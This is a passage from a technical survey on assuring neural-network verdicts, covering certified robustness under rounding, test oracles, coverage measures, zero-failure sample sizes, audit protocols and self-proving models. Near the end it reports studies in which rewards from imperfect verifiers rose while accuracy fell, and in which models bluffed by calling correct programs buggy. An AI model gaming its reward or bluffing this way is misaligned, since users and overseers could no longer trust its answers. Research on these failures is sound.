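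The certifier first calculates, once for each network, a limit L on how fast one label's lead over another can change as the input changes. It then approves a verdict as robust if the winning label's lead over every rival is greater than L · ε, where ε is the largest change to the input. If the lead is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label can't change. If ε is 0.7, the upper limit on how much the lead can shrink is 3.5, which is more than the lead, so the certifier doesn't approve the verdict, even though it may be robust.

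Even such a short calculation is easy to get wrong. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier, unverified certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. One made it approve any output in which all the scores were equal, although the slightest change to the input might change the classification. Another made it underestimate L for some networks. On a network that exploited the second fault, the earlier certifier reported that 98.42% of test digits were correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the digits it approved.

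The Dafny proof rules out all three faults, though it takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms. The certifier also calculates with exact fractions, which makes it slow to set up. Finding L took 17 minutes for a network that classifies handwritten digits and 19 hours for one that classifies the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. After that, each verdict took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier approved almost as many of the digits as the unverified one did, 95.74% against 95.76%.

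The certifier handles only networks with fully connected ReLU layers and no bias terms, and it gives useful results only if the network was trained to keep L small. Its specification describes the network in real arithmetic, so the proof covers all of the certifier's code but not the rounding in the network being certified.

### Making allowance for the network's rounding

Murray's own certifier takes that rounding into account. Simply choosing a larger L wouldn't work, because L · ε shrinks towards 0 as two inputs get closer, while rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close they are. Murray instead subtracts two allowances from the lead:

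lead − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ limits how much rounding can change the lead at the original input, and E₂ limits this change at every other input within ε. If E₁ and E₂ are both 0.01, the example gives 3 − 1.5 − 0.02 = 1.48 and the certifier approves the verdict, but if both are 1, the result is −0.5 and the certifier does not approve it. Both limits hold for any order of addition. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

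The cost is that some verdicts lose their approval. Here are the shares of test inputs that the certifier approved as robust on five of Murray's six networks:

| Test set | Assuming real arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
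| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how far the results differed. This gives smaller allowances than assuming the worst case at every layer, and the guarantee is equally strong, but it requires running each network twice.

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the task. The allowances grow with the overall size of the input, and the photographs are very large compared with the change that the certifier has to rule out. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the network for letters and digits has the same layout and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

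Time is not a serious obstacle. Murray calculated L mostly in double precision while tracking the rounding errors, which cut the preparation for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds. Each verdict then took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The certifier withheld approval in every case where Murray's searches had refuted a certificate. In a 16-bit format, though, the allowances become so large that it approves nothing.

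ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knows of for networks of this size, also accounts for the network's rounding. In its single-precision mode, it verified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers Murray tried.

Neither certifier gives a complete guarantee. Tobler and colleagues verified their code but left out the network's rounding. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but applied it using about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also assumes that the processor follows standard rounding rules, and it doesn't yet cover reduced-precision accelerators or hardware-specific operations.

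### Networks that add without rounding

A network can also avoid rounding. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a description of the task, without training. Most of the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions such as 0.25, which become whole numbers in suitable units.

Their main condition is that, for each neuron in the network, the absolute values of the terms it adds total at most 2²⁴, measured in those units. Single precision can then store every intermediate result exactly, whatever the order of addition. The sum at the start fails this condition because the absolute values of its terms total 33,554,433.

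A unit that subtracts 4,000 from the dose easily meets the condition, because the total is at most 24,000 for whole-milligram doses up to 20,000. If every unit in the network meets the condition, the deployed network computes exactly what the real-number version does. Running the deployed network on all 20,001 possible doses would then give the hospital a proof that holds for any order of addition.

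Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks as exact, each in about a minute or less. One of the 12 works out the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off until someone corrected it. Another checks 16-digit card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ of these, too many to try, but the network can reach only 145 internal states as it adds up the digits, so the researchers checked those instead.

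Weights such as 0.01 have no short binary form, so the condition fails and the researchers bound the error instead. For a network that calculates income tax, they proved that the answer is within $1.90 of the correct tax, whatever the order of addition. In the one order they tested, the answer was within $0.18 at every whole dollar of income.

Each certificate specifies the arithmetic it depends on, which is single precision or better with standard rounding. Several settings that speed up networks invalidate the certificate, including 16-bit modes and the reduced-precision TF32 mode of some graphics processors. For example, one network that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 in single precision, but is wrong from the first step in a 16-bit format.

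The method depends on tidy weights and a task with an exact rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for implementing a rule on its own. They see more use for these networks where the hardware accepts only a network or where a larger model combines learned and exact parts. A pedestrian detector has neither tidy weights nor an exact rule, so its developer would have to bound the rounding error, as Murray does, or fix the deployment environment and verify the network as it runs there.

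## Testing a system that returns only a verdict

A test runs the deployed classifier, so it captures the effects of rounding and hardware that a proof may leave out, and the tester doesn't need the weights. But the tester has to decide whether each verdict was correct, and then work out how much they can infer about untested inputs from a series of correct verdicts.

### Who decides whether a verdict is right?

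A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Running it on 1900 and getting "false" is easy, but to know that "false" is correct, the tester must know from another source that 1900 was not a leap year.

The oracle can check the hospital's dose rule by comparing the dose with 4,000 mg, but no such formula exists for identifying pedestrians in photographs. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), which contains guidelines on testing AI-based systems, describes this "test oracle problem" as the main challenge in the field.

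The usual oracle is a person. Pharmacists might label 1,000 old prescriptions, and the tester would compare the classifier's verdicts with their labels. This comparison can't reveal a mistake that the pharmacists also make. Suppose two drugs are dangerous together but the pharmacists don't know it. They label the combination "pass". The classifier, trained on labels from similar pharmacists, passes it too, so the tester counts the verdict as correct.

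People also disagree about which verdicts are correct. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, and calls it unreasonable to assume a system has a single true oracle. If two pharmacists would label a borderline prescription differently, the test result depends on which of them labelled it.

### Comparing with a second system

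In back-to-back testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems and saves labour by investigating only the inputs on which their verdicts differ. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early paper on testing neural networks, generated inputs designed to make similar networks disagree.

The method can't reveal a mistake that both systems make. *FCP*'s two translating models, for example, misread the gift card rule in the same way. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a similar limit for ordinary programs. It confirms a test's expected answer only if every program in a panel of accepted solutions produces that answer, but the programs may still share a hidden defect. Classifiers that learned from the same data are especially likely to share mistakes. A second hospital classifier trained on the same pharmacists' decisions would probably pass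 the dangerous combination too.

Sometimes the second system is exact. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests a language model that answers questions about a decision problem. The second system here is a model checker, a program that calculates the right answers from a mathematical description of the problem. This works only where such a description exists.

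### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks a relation that the verdicts on related inputs must satisfy. For example, the hospital could rewrite a dose of 4,200 mg as 4.2 g and require the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Another relation might require that raising the dose never changes "flag" to "pass".

A classifier that passes every prescription satisfies both relations, so these tests can't reveal a mistake that is consistent across related inputs. The tester can also choose a bad relation. As with local robustness, requiring the same verdict after a small change in dose would fail a correct classifier near its cutoff.

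If an input has a trusted label, the tester can reuse that label for altered versions of the input. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does this with alterations such as blur, zoom and contrast. Its robustness score is the share of test inputs that still get the right label after an alteration. If a classifier scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three separate alterations and their effects are independent, its score for all three together would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. But real alterations can interact, and a lane detector that handles fog and motion blur separately may fail when both are present.

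The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Three alterations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations. Arif and colleagues run only the tests with one or two alterations and train a second model to predict the rest. On five classification tasks, the error in the overall robustness estimate was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. Results for larger combinations are predictions, so the method could miss an unusual interaction among three alterations.

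### Faults in the oracle

Testers rarely test the oracle, even though every test uses it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a serious fault involving τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks by changing a database. The oracle runs a reference solution to get the correct final database, then compares the result with the database the agent left. The fault was that it ran the reference solution in the agent's own database and never restored that database.

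The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it based its comparison on the database before the change. Chen's testing software scored each run again afterwards, when the database already contained the reference solution. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent came first.

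Chen recommends testing an oracle on cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. The hospital could similarly run its tests on a program that approves every prescription, which should fail, and one that applies the dose rule exactly, which should pass. Chen's full set of eight checks detected 54 of 57 planted faults.

### Neuron coverage

Even with a good oracle, the tester has to decide which inputs to try. Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, because a test suite can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. Code coverage is of little use for a simple layered network, which executes the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Measuring it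 requires access to the inside of the network, so a tester who sees only verdicts would need the owner's help.

Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests find a fault, even in a tiny network. Consider again the network with this score:

score = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The rule requires a positive score for every x from −1 to 1. With a threshold of 0, the test x = 0.5 activates the first unit and x = −0.5 activates the second, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both tests pass with a score of 0.3. The network still violates the rule at x = 1, where its score is −0.2.

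A finer measure divides the range of outputs that each unit produced during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If the range here is 0 to 1 and k is 10, full coverage requires an output of at least 0.9, which would expose the fault. In a larger network, a fault may depend on a combination of outputs from many units, and tests can reach every section of each unit's range without covering all the combinations.

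Other measures are based on how the units' outputs vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that adding tests can lower a leading measure of this kind, called NLC. For example, if one unit outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

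### Does coverage predict faults?

For ordinary software, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that early studies consistently found a positive association between how thorough a test suite was and how well it detected faults, although the programs studied were fairly small.

The results for neural networks are much weaker. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that different test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Harel and colleagues in which increasing neuron coverage could make test inputs less natural, and coverage sometimes correlated negatively with fault detection.

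In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They altered texts slightly and compared the altered texts that caused a misclassification with those that didn't. If coverage tracked faults, the texts that caused errors should have added much more coverage. They added only 0.32% more, which suggests that most of the extra coverage came from the texts being new.

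Coverage was more useful as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it tracked how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 it tracked how evenly they were divided among categories. Using coverage to guide test creation increased the number of misclassified texts by less than 5%.

Kim and colleagues point out that coverage and fault detection are different aims. A single input may trigger a fault while covering very little of the network, and a broad set of ordinary inputs may trigger none. High coverage therefore doesn't show how often a classifier fails, and the tester needs a random sample to estimate that.

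### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose the classifier gives a wrong verdict on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive. A randomly drawn input gets the right verdict with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n independent inputs all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a classifier with a failure rate of p or more to have at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

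n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion |

For small p, claiming with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p randomly drawn tests, all of them passed. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 3 billion tests, which would take about 95 years at one per second. If the hospital runs 10,000 randomly drawn prescriptions above 4,000 mg through its classifier and all are flagged, it can claim with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prescriptions.

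The 95% describes the testing procedure and isn't the probability that this classifier is good. A classifier that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests. Suppose the hospital keeps retraining, tests each version on a fresh sample and stops at the first one that passes. If each of 20 versions fails on 1 input in 1,000, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

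The formula also applies only if no test fails. To allow one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 4,740 tests and would have to choose that plan before seeing any results.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the real failure rate can be twice the calculated limit. Inconclusive runs also can't count as passes. The calculation makes further assumptions about the sample, the classifier and the conditions of use.

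The test inputs must be independent. Suppose the hospital tests 2,990 prescriptions from 299 patients, each with ten nearly identical repeats. If the classifier always treats a patient's ten prescriptions alike, the hospital has effectively run only 299 tests, so it can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. Consecutive frames from a car's camera cause the same problem, and errors that are correlated over time can also matter when the classifier is in use.

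The developer must not have used the test inputs to improve the classifier. A classifier adjusted until it passes a known set of prescriptions may do no better on others. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an outsider can audit claims about a model. It therefore assumes that the auditor collects the data after training has finished and that the owner doesn't change the model afterwards.

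That second condition often fails too. Developers retrain classifiers, suppliers update online services without changing their names, and engineers alter the software that prepares the inputs. A retrained classifier may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly, so the hospital can't carry over the old result without further evidence.

The test inputs must also resemble the inputs in use. Suppose a classifier never misjudges an adult's prescription but misjudges 10% of children's. If the hospital tests it only on adults' prescriptions, it will pass every test. If 5% of the prescriptions in use are for children, the failure rate will be 0.5%, five times the 1 in 1,000 that the hospital thought it had ruled out.

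Couteau and colleagues show how much such a shift can change the results. If the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most τ between the test population and the real one, the failure rate also differs by at most τ. With τ = 1%, an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in testing becomes 1.1% in use.

For a subgroup that makes up a share β of the test population, the difference can be as large as 2τ/(β − τ). If children account for 5% of the test prescriptions, this is 0.02/0.04, so the failure rate for children could change by up to 50 percentage points. The hospital may not know τ, and estimating it can require a lot of data from the real population.

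### Test settings that change the verdict

A tester's choice of settings can also affect the result. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested two models that process video, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano and Meta's V-JEPA 2. Each of the 506 tests paired a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a solid object stopping at a barrier and a solid object passing through it. A model passed if it rated the possible video as more plausible.

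Each test used four settings, which controlled how many frames Cosmos received and how much earlier video V-JEPA used for its predictions. A model that was right with three or four settings passed the test, and one that was right with none or one failed. An even split was inconclusive. Of the 875 passes and fails across the two models, 263 (30.1%) included at least one setting that gave the opposite result. Another 126 tests split evenly. Repeating a run with the same setting gave the same answer, so random variation wasn't the cause. This dependence on the settings isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since a short selection of frames may leave out the impossible event.

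Huo and colleagues also found that an average score can hide the effects of changes in the testing software. Their code for V-JEPA had mistakenly included empty entries when averaging the model's prediction errors. Fixing this raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the outcomes of 11 tests, of which six improved and five got worse.

A deliberate change to how the model used earlier video raised accuracy further, from 48.5% to 51.1%, although the number of tests passed fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because it was calculated only from tests that ended in a pass or fail, and the number of those fell from 470 to 442. The change altered 214 outcomes, 114 of them for the worse.

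The settings are therefore part of the system under test. If the hospital tests its classifier on high-resolution scans of handwritten prescriptions but uses low-resolution scans in practice, the zero-failure bound applies to a system the hospital doesn't use.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

Suppose a supplier claims its classifier gets 10% of prescriptions wrong. An auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of 10%, and reject it if the true rate is more than 6 points away. Either decision is acceptable in between. The gap between these limits is g = 0.05.

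The auditor has to collect a sample of prescriptions, run the classifier on them, and ask a pharmacist to judge each verdict. Working alone, it needs on the order of 1/g² prescriptions and as many evaluations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 2,952 prescriptions are enough to keep the chance of a wrong decision to at most 5%.

Couteau and colleagues show that the supplier can do most of the evaluations even if the auditor doesn't trust it. The simplest method they describe has three steps:

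1. The auditor collects a random sample and sends it to the supplier.
2. The supplier evaluates every prescription and returns a list of which verdicts were right and wrong.
3. The auditor checks that the error rate in the list is close enough to the claim. It then evaluates a few randomly chosen prescriptions itself and rejects the claim if any result differs from the list.

The supplier must return the list before it learns which entries the auditor will check. If the true error rate is more than 6 points from the claim and the sample is representative, the supplier can pass the first part of step 3 only by falsifying more than g/4 of the entries, or 1.25%. The auditor's checks are then a zero-failure test of the list. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance that these checks miss the falsification and another 2.5% chance that the sample is unrepresentative, it needs 294 evaluations and a sample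 of 14,023 prescriptions.

The method therefore cuts the auditor's evaluations to about a tenth, but requires almost five times as many prescriptions. It makes sense if a pharmacist's time is expensive and prescriptions are easy to collect. The advantage increases as the gap g shrinks, because the auditor's evaluations grow as 1/g instead of 1/g².

Couteau and colleagues prove that when the error rate isn't close to 0 or 100%, the supplier's help can't reduce the sample below the order of 1/g², however many messages the two sides exchange. A dishonest supplier can answer exactly as if the claim were true, so the auditor's only evidence about the real population is the sample. When the error rate is close to 0, the auditor can use the zero-failure test, which needs a sample only on the order of 1/g.

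The auditor can avoid collecting the sample if a public program generates artificial prescriptions from random numbers. The auditor then needs to generate only the few prescriptions it checks. The random numbers could come from a lottery draw held after the supplier has fixed the classifier, and any number of auditors could reuse the supplier's evaluations. The result would apply only to the artificial prescriptions, unless someone also shows that they resemble real ones.

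### When the two sides score differently

So far, the auditor and the supplier have agreed on which verdicts are wrong. If their pharmacists disagree on up to 2% of prescriptions (k = 0.02), the two resulting error rates can differ by up to 2 percentage points. For graded scores, k limits the average difference between the scores.

If the supplier's pharmacists find an error rate of 11%, the supplier's claim of 10% is acceptable, but the auditor's pharmacists may find 13%. If the supplier's pharmacists find just over 16%, the auditor should reject the claim, but the auditor's pharmacists may find just over 14%. The auditor therefore has to distinguish 13% from just over 14%. In general, the usable gap is g − 2k, which here is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. If k were 0.025, the usable gap would be zero.

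Couteau and colleagues give a method that tolerates such disagreement. It needs on the order of 1/(g − 2k)² samples and g/(g − 2k)² evaluations by the auditor. In the example, disagreement multiplies both numbers by 25.

The actual numbers are less attractive than these orders suggest. With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs about 1.75 million prescriptions and 66,000 evaluations. Working alone, it could distinguish the two rates with about 74,000 prescriptions and 74,000 evaluations. A tighter analysis might reduce the amount of data needed, but reducing k with clearer scoring instructions would probably help more.

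The method assumes the limit on disagreement without checking it. It also certifies the error rate according to the supplier's scoring, which the hospital may not consider the right standard.

### Two suppliers who check each other

An auditor can need even fewer evaluations if two competing parties examine the same classifiers. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study how to choose the better of two models with help from two such parties, at least one of which is honest.

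Suppose two suppliers each want the hospital to buy their classifier, and one of them is honest. The hospital sends both suppliers the same random prescriptions. For each prescription, each supplier reports the verdicts of both classifiers and the right answer. If the reports differ, the hospital checks one disputed item. Whichever supplier reported that item wrongly must be dishonest, so the hospital uses the other supplier's reports for everything. If the reports never differ, they must be correct, because they match the honest supplier's.

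One check is enough, no matter how many prescriptions the sample contains. Canetti and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses a single untrusted helper and requires on the order of 1/η labelled examples that the helper can't see, where η is the acceptable error. They are considering cases where finding the right answer is very expensive, such as a laboratory experiment to test a prediction about proteins.

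They also consider two models so accurate that a random sample might contain no errors by either. Their method samples only inputs on which the models disagree. In the simplest setting, the buyer again makes one check and usually chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any chosen ε > 0. However, the helpers' work can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general.

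The guarantee depends on at least one supplier reporting correctly. If both suppliers report that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, the hospital will have no disagreement to check.

### A failure rate set by a regulator

None of these calculations determines what failure rate is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate and a range of operating conditions before testing begins. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system stays below that rate. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require evidence of safety without specifying an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it.

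The proposed test, RoMA, randomly alters an input, such as a photograph, many times. For each altered version, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a wrong label's score would cross a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

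Levy and Perl call this a black-box method because it doesn't need the weights, but it does need the scores. An outsider who sees only verdicts can't use it and has to count failures instead.

The example is a car's emergency braking system with a maximum failure rate of one in a billion per hour of operation, a standard borrowed from aviation. It divides the permitted risk among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and weights each by how often it occurs. This shows how the procedure would work, but the example doesn't include test results for a real braking system.

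Such a low rate would be very hard to establish this way. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality for the sampling margin, which they say lets developers calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, while a zero-failure test would need about 4.6 billion. The sampling also measures failures per altered photograph, so someone would have to convert the result into failures per hour.

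RoMA fits a curve to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, so its estimate depends on the curve's accuracy at the extreme end. Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1% of exact values for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. An error of that size is acceptable for a failure rate of 10%, but it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

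The scores don't always follow a normal distribution, and they often failed the normality test when language models were given text with random typing errors. In one comparison, RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, but the method offers no formal guarantee without normality. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of conditions until the scores pass the test, and recording which conditions remain uncertified.

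They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow group of inputs on which the network fails badly, and they exclude deliberate attacks. The developer would have to repeat the test after any significant update or change in operating conditions.

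## Verdicts that come with checkable evidence

A statistical test can put an upper bound on how often the hospital's classifier is wrong, but a pharmacist holding one prescription wants to know whether the verdict on that prescription is right. A witness, which is checkable evidence for a single verdict, addresses that question. Jülich demands one for verdicts of public importance.

Suppose a manager has a list of pairs of colleagues who refuse to work together and wants to know whether everyone can be split into two teams that keep each pair apart. An ordinary program returns "yes" or "no", and the manager has to trust it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses an equivalent problem to introduce programs that also return a witness. The witness for "yes" is the two teams, and the witness for "no" is a ring with an odd number of people, such as Ann, Bob and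 Carl, in which each person refuses to work with the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The manager can check either witness against the list without knowing how the program works.

### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w. A checker then reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, state the condition that makes this work:

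if φ(x) and W(x, y, w), then ψ(x, y)

Here φ is the precondition, ψ is the postcondition and W is the test the checker runs. Someone has to prove this implication once. After that, every output the checker accepts is correct, provided the input meets the precondition.

Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 12 and 18, the extended Euclidean algorithm returns 6, with the numbers −1 and 1 as a witness. The checker confirms two things:

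1. 6 divides both 12 and 18.
2. 6 = (−1)·12 + 1·18.

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor of 12 and 18. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides 12 and 18 also divides (−1)·12 + 1·18, which is 6. Both checks are necessary. The wrong answer 3 passes the first but fails the second, since every sum of integer multiples of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6. The wrong answer 12 passes the second, as 12 = 1·12 + 0·18, but fails the first because it doesn't divide 18.

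A rejection is less informative. If the program returned 6 with the numbers 1 and −1, the sum would be −6 and the checker would reject a correct answer.

The developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, adopted this approach after an error in a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. An early version answered "no" for some networks that can be drawn this way. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recount in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that the developers began to rewrite the library around 1995 so that its programs return witnesses. The program that tests networks now returns a layout with a "yes" and, with a "no", a part of the network that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

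For years the developers assumed that the checkers were too simple to be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove some of them correct, they found a mistake in one. The program it checks chooses as many pairs of people as possible from a list of permitted pairs, without using anyone twice. The checker never tested whether the chosen pairs were on the list, so if Ann and Bob were the only permitted pair, it could accept "Carl and Dora".

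Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan pioneered program checking, which mainly concerns programs that return no witness. In Freivalds' well-known test of this kind, the checker tests whether C = A·B by picking a random list r of 0s and 1s and comparing A·(B·r) with C·r. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes ten independent checks with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

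McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. But their construction, which they call artificial, needs a formal proof that the original program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a typical learned classifier, so its witnesses have to be produced another way.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a network to produce the witness itself. Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier here is a short, hand-written program that judges one answer at a time. It may ask the model several questions before it accepts or rejects, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

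- Completeness: some honest prover can convince it of the right answer for every input.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with probability above a small number s.

Soundness is a theorem about the verifier that holds for every possible prover, even one with access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights. The network's ability to produce proofs does, and training can improve that ability only on the inputs it samples. Amit and colleagues therefore define success as an average. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its proofs on at least a share β of inputs from a stated distribution. It then answers at least a share β − s correctly, where s is the limit on the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. If the inputs change, the model may stop producing accepted proofs,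 but the limit s still holds.

Transcript Learning, one of two proposed training methods, trains the model to imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. An honest prover can generate these records if it is fast enough. Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes work backwards, for example by choosing prime factors and multiplying them to get the number to be factored. This makes training problems easy to produce, but the model may learn patterns specific to how the problems were generated instead of a general method.

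The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs no records. The model attempts an answer and a proof, and the trainer runs the verifier on them and updates the model to make accepted attempts more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning.

They tested both methods on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. Each proof was a pair of multipliers, as in the 12 and 18 example, and the verifier sent no queries. For this task s is 0, so the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

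| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

RLVF took four million iterations to reach its result, starting from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers. The best model instead learned from records that included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, and reached 96% in 100,000 iterations. It also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the records contained, so it had not merely learned to copy those steps.

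A user who keeps only the proved answers gets answers for 96% of inputs, with no errors. The model that gives only answers is wrong on about 2 in 1,000 inputs, and the user can't tell which. However, this task doesn't require a network, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the answer and the multipliers. Self-proving models would be more useful for problems whose proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Each new task currently needs its own training.

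### Training with weaker checks

RLVF has since become common under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), and developers now use it to train large language models. The check is often weaker than a sound verifier. In an experiment with a language model, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the reward from an imperfect verifier rose during training while the share of correct answers fell.

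In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when only one of two verdicts can be supported by a witness. A model reads a short program and answers "buggy" or "correct". It must support "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward r if a checker confirms the failure. "Correct" earns b without a check, even when the program has a bug.

If a share p of the model's counterexamples work and each working one earns a reward r, answering "buggy" on a faulty program earns pr on average. The model should therefore stay honest if pr is greater than b. For one model p was 0.735, so with b = 1 the reward for a counterexample has to exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36. Across three kinds of task, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on most cases. But raising the reward until pr was three times b caused two models to call about half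 of the correct programs buggy.

The problem disappeared when the model could give a witness for either verdict. In a logic task, it had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A derivation is a witness that the statement follows, and a complete list of everything that does follow is a witness that it doesn't. When the model was rewarded only for valid witnesses, it gave the right verdict on 90–99.5% of the statements that did not follow.

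Other researchers have replaced the hand-written verifier with a learned one. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider tasks for which an exact checker is hard to write, such as judging whether code meets a request in ordinary English. Their verifier is a network that learns from labelled examples how to question the prover. It can handle more tasks than a hand-written verifier, but its soundness has to be tested empirically, and a low error rate on the examples doesn't rule out an argument that would fool it on some other input.

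Training a model to produce proofs can also reduce its accuracy, as it did slightly in the greatest common divisor experiment. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver model unchanged and training a second model to turn its solution into a checkable proof with the same answer.

### Which verdicts can have a witness?

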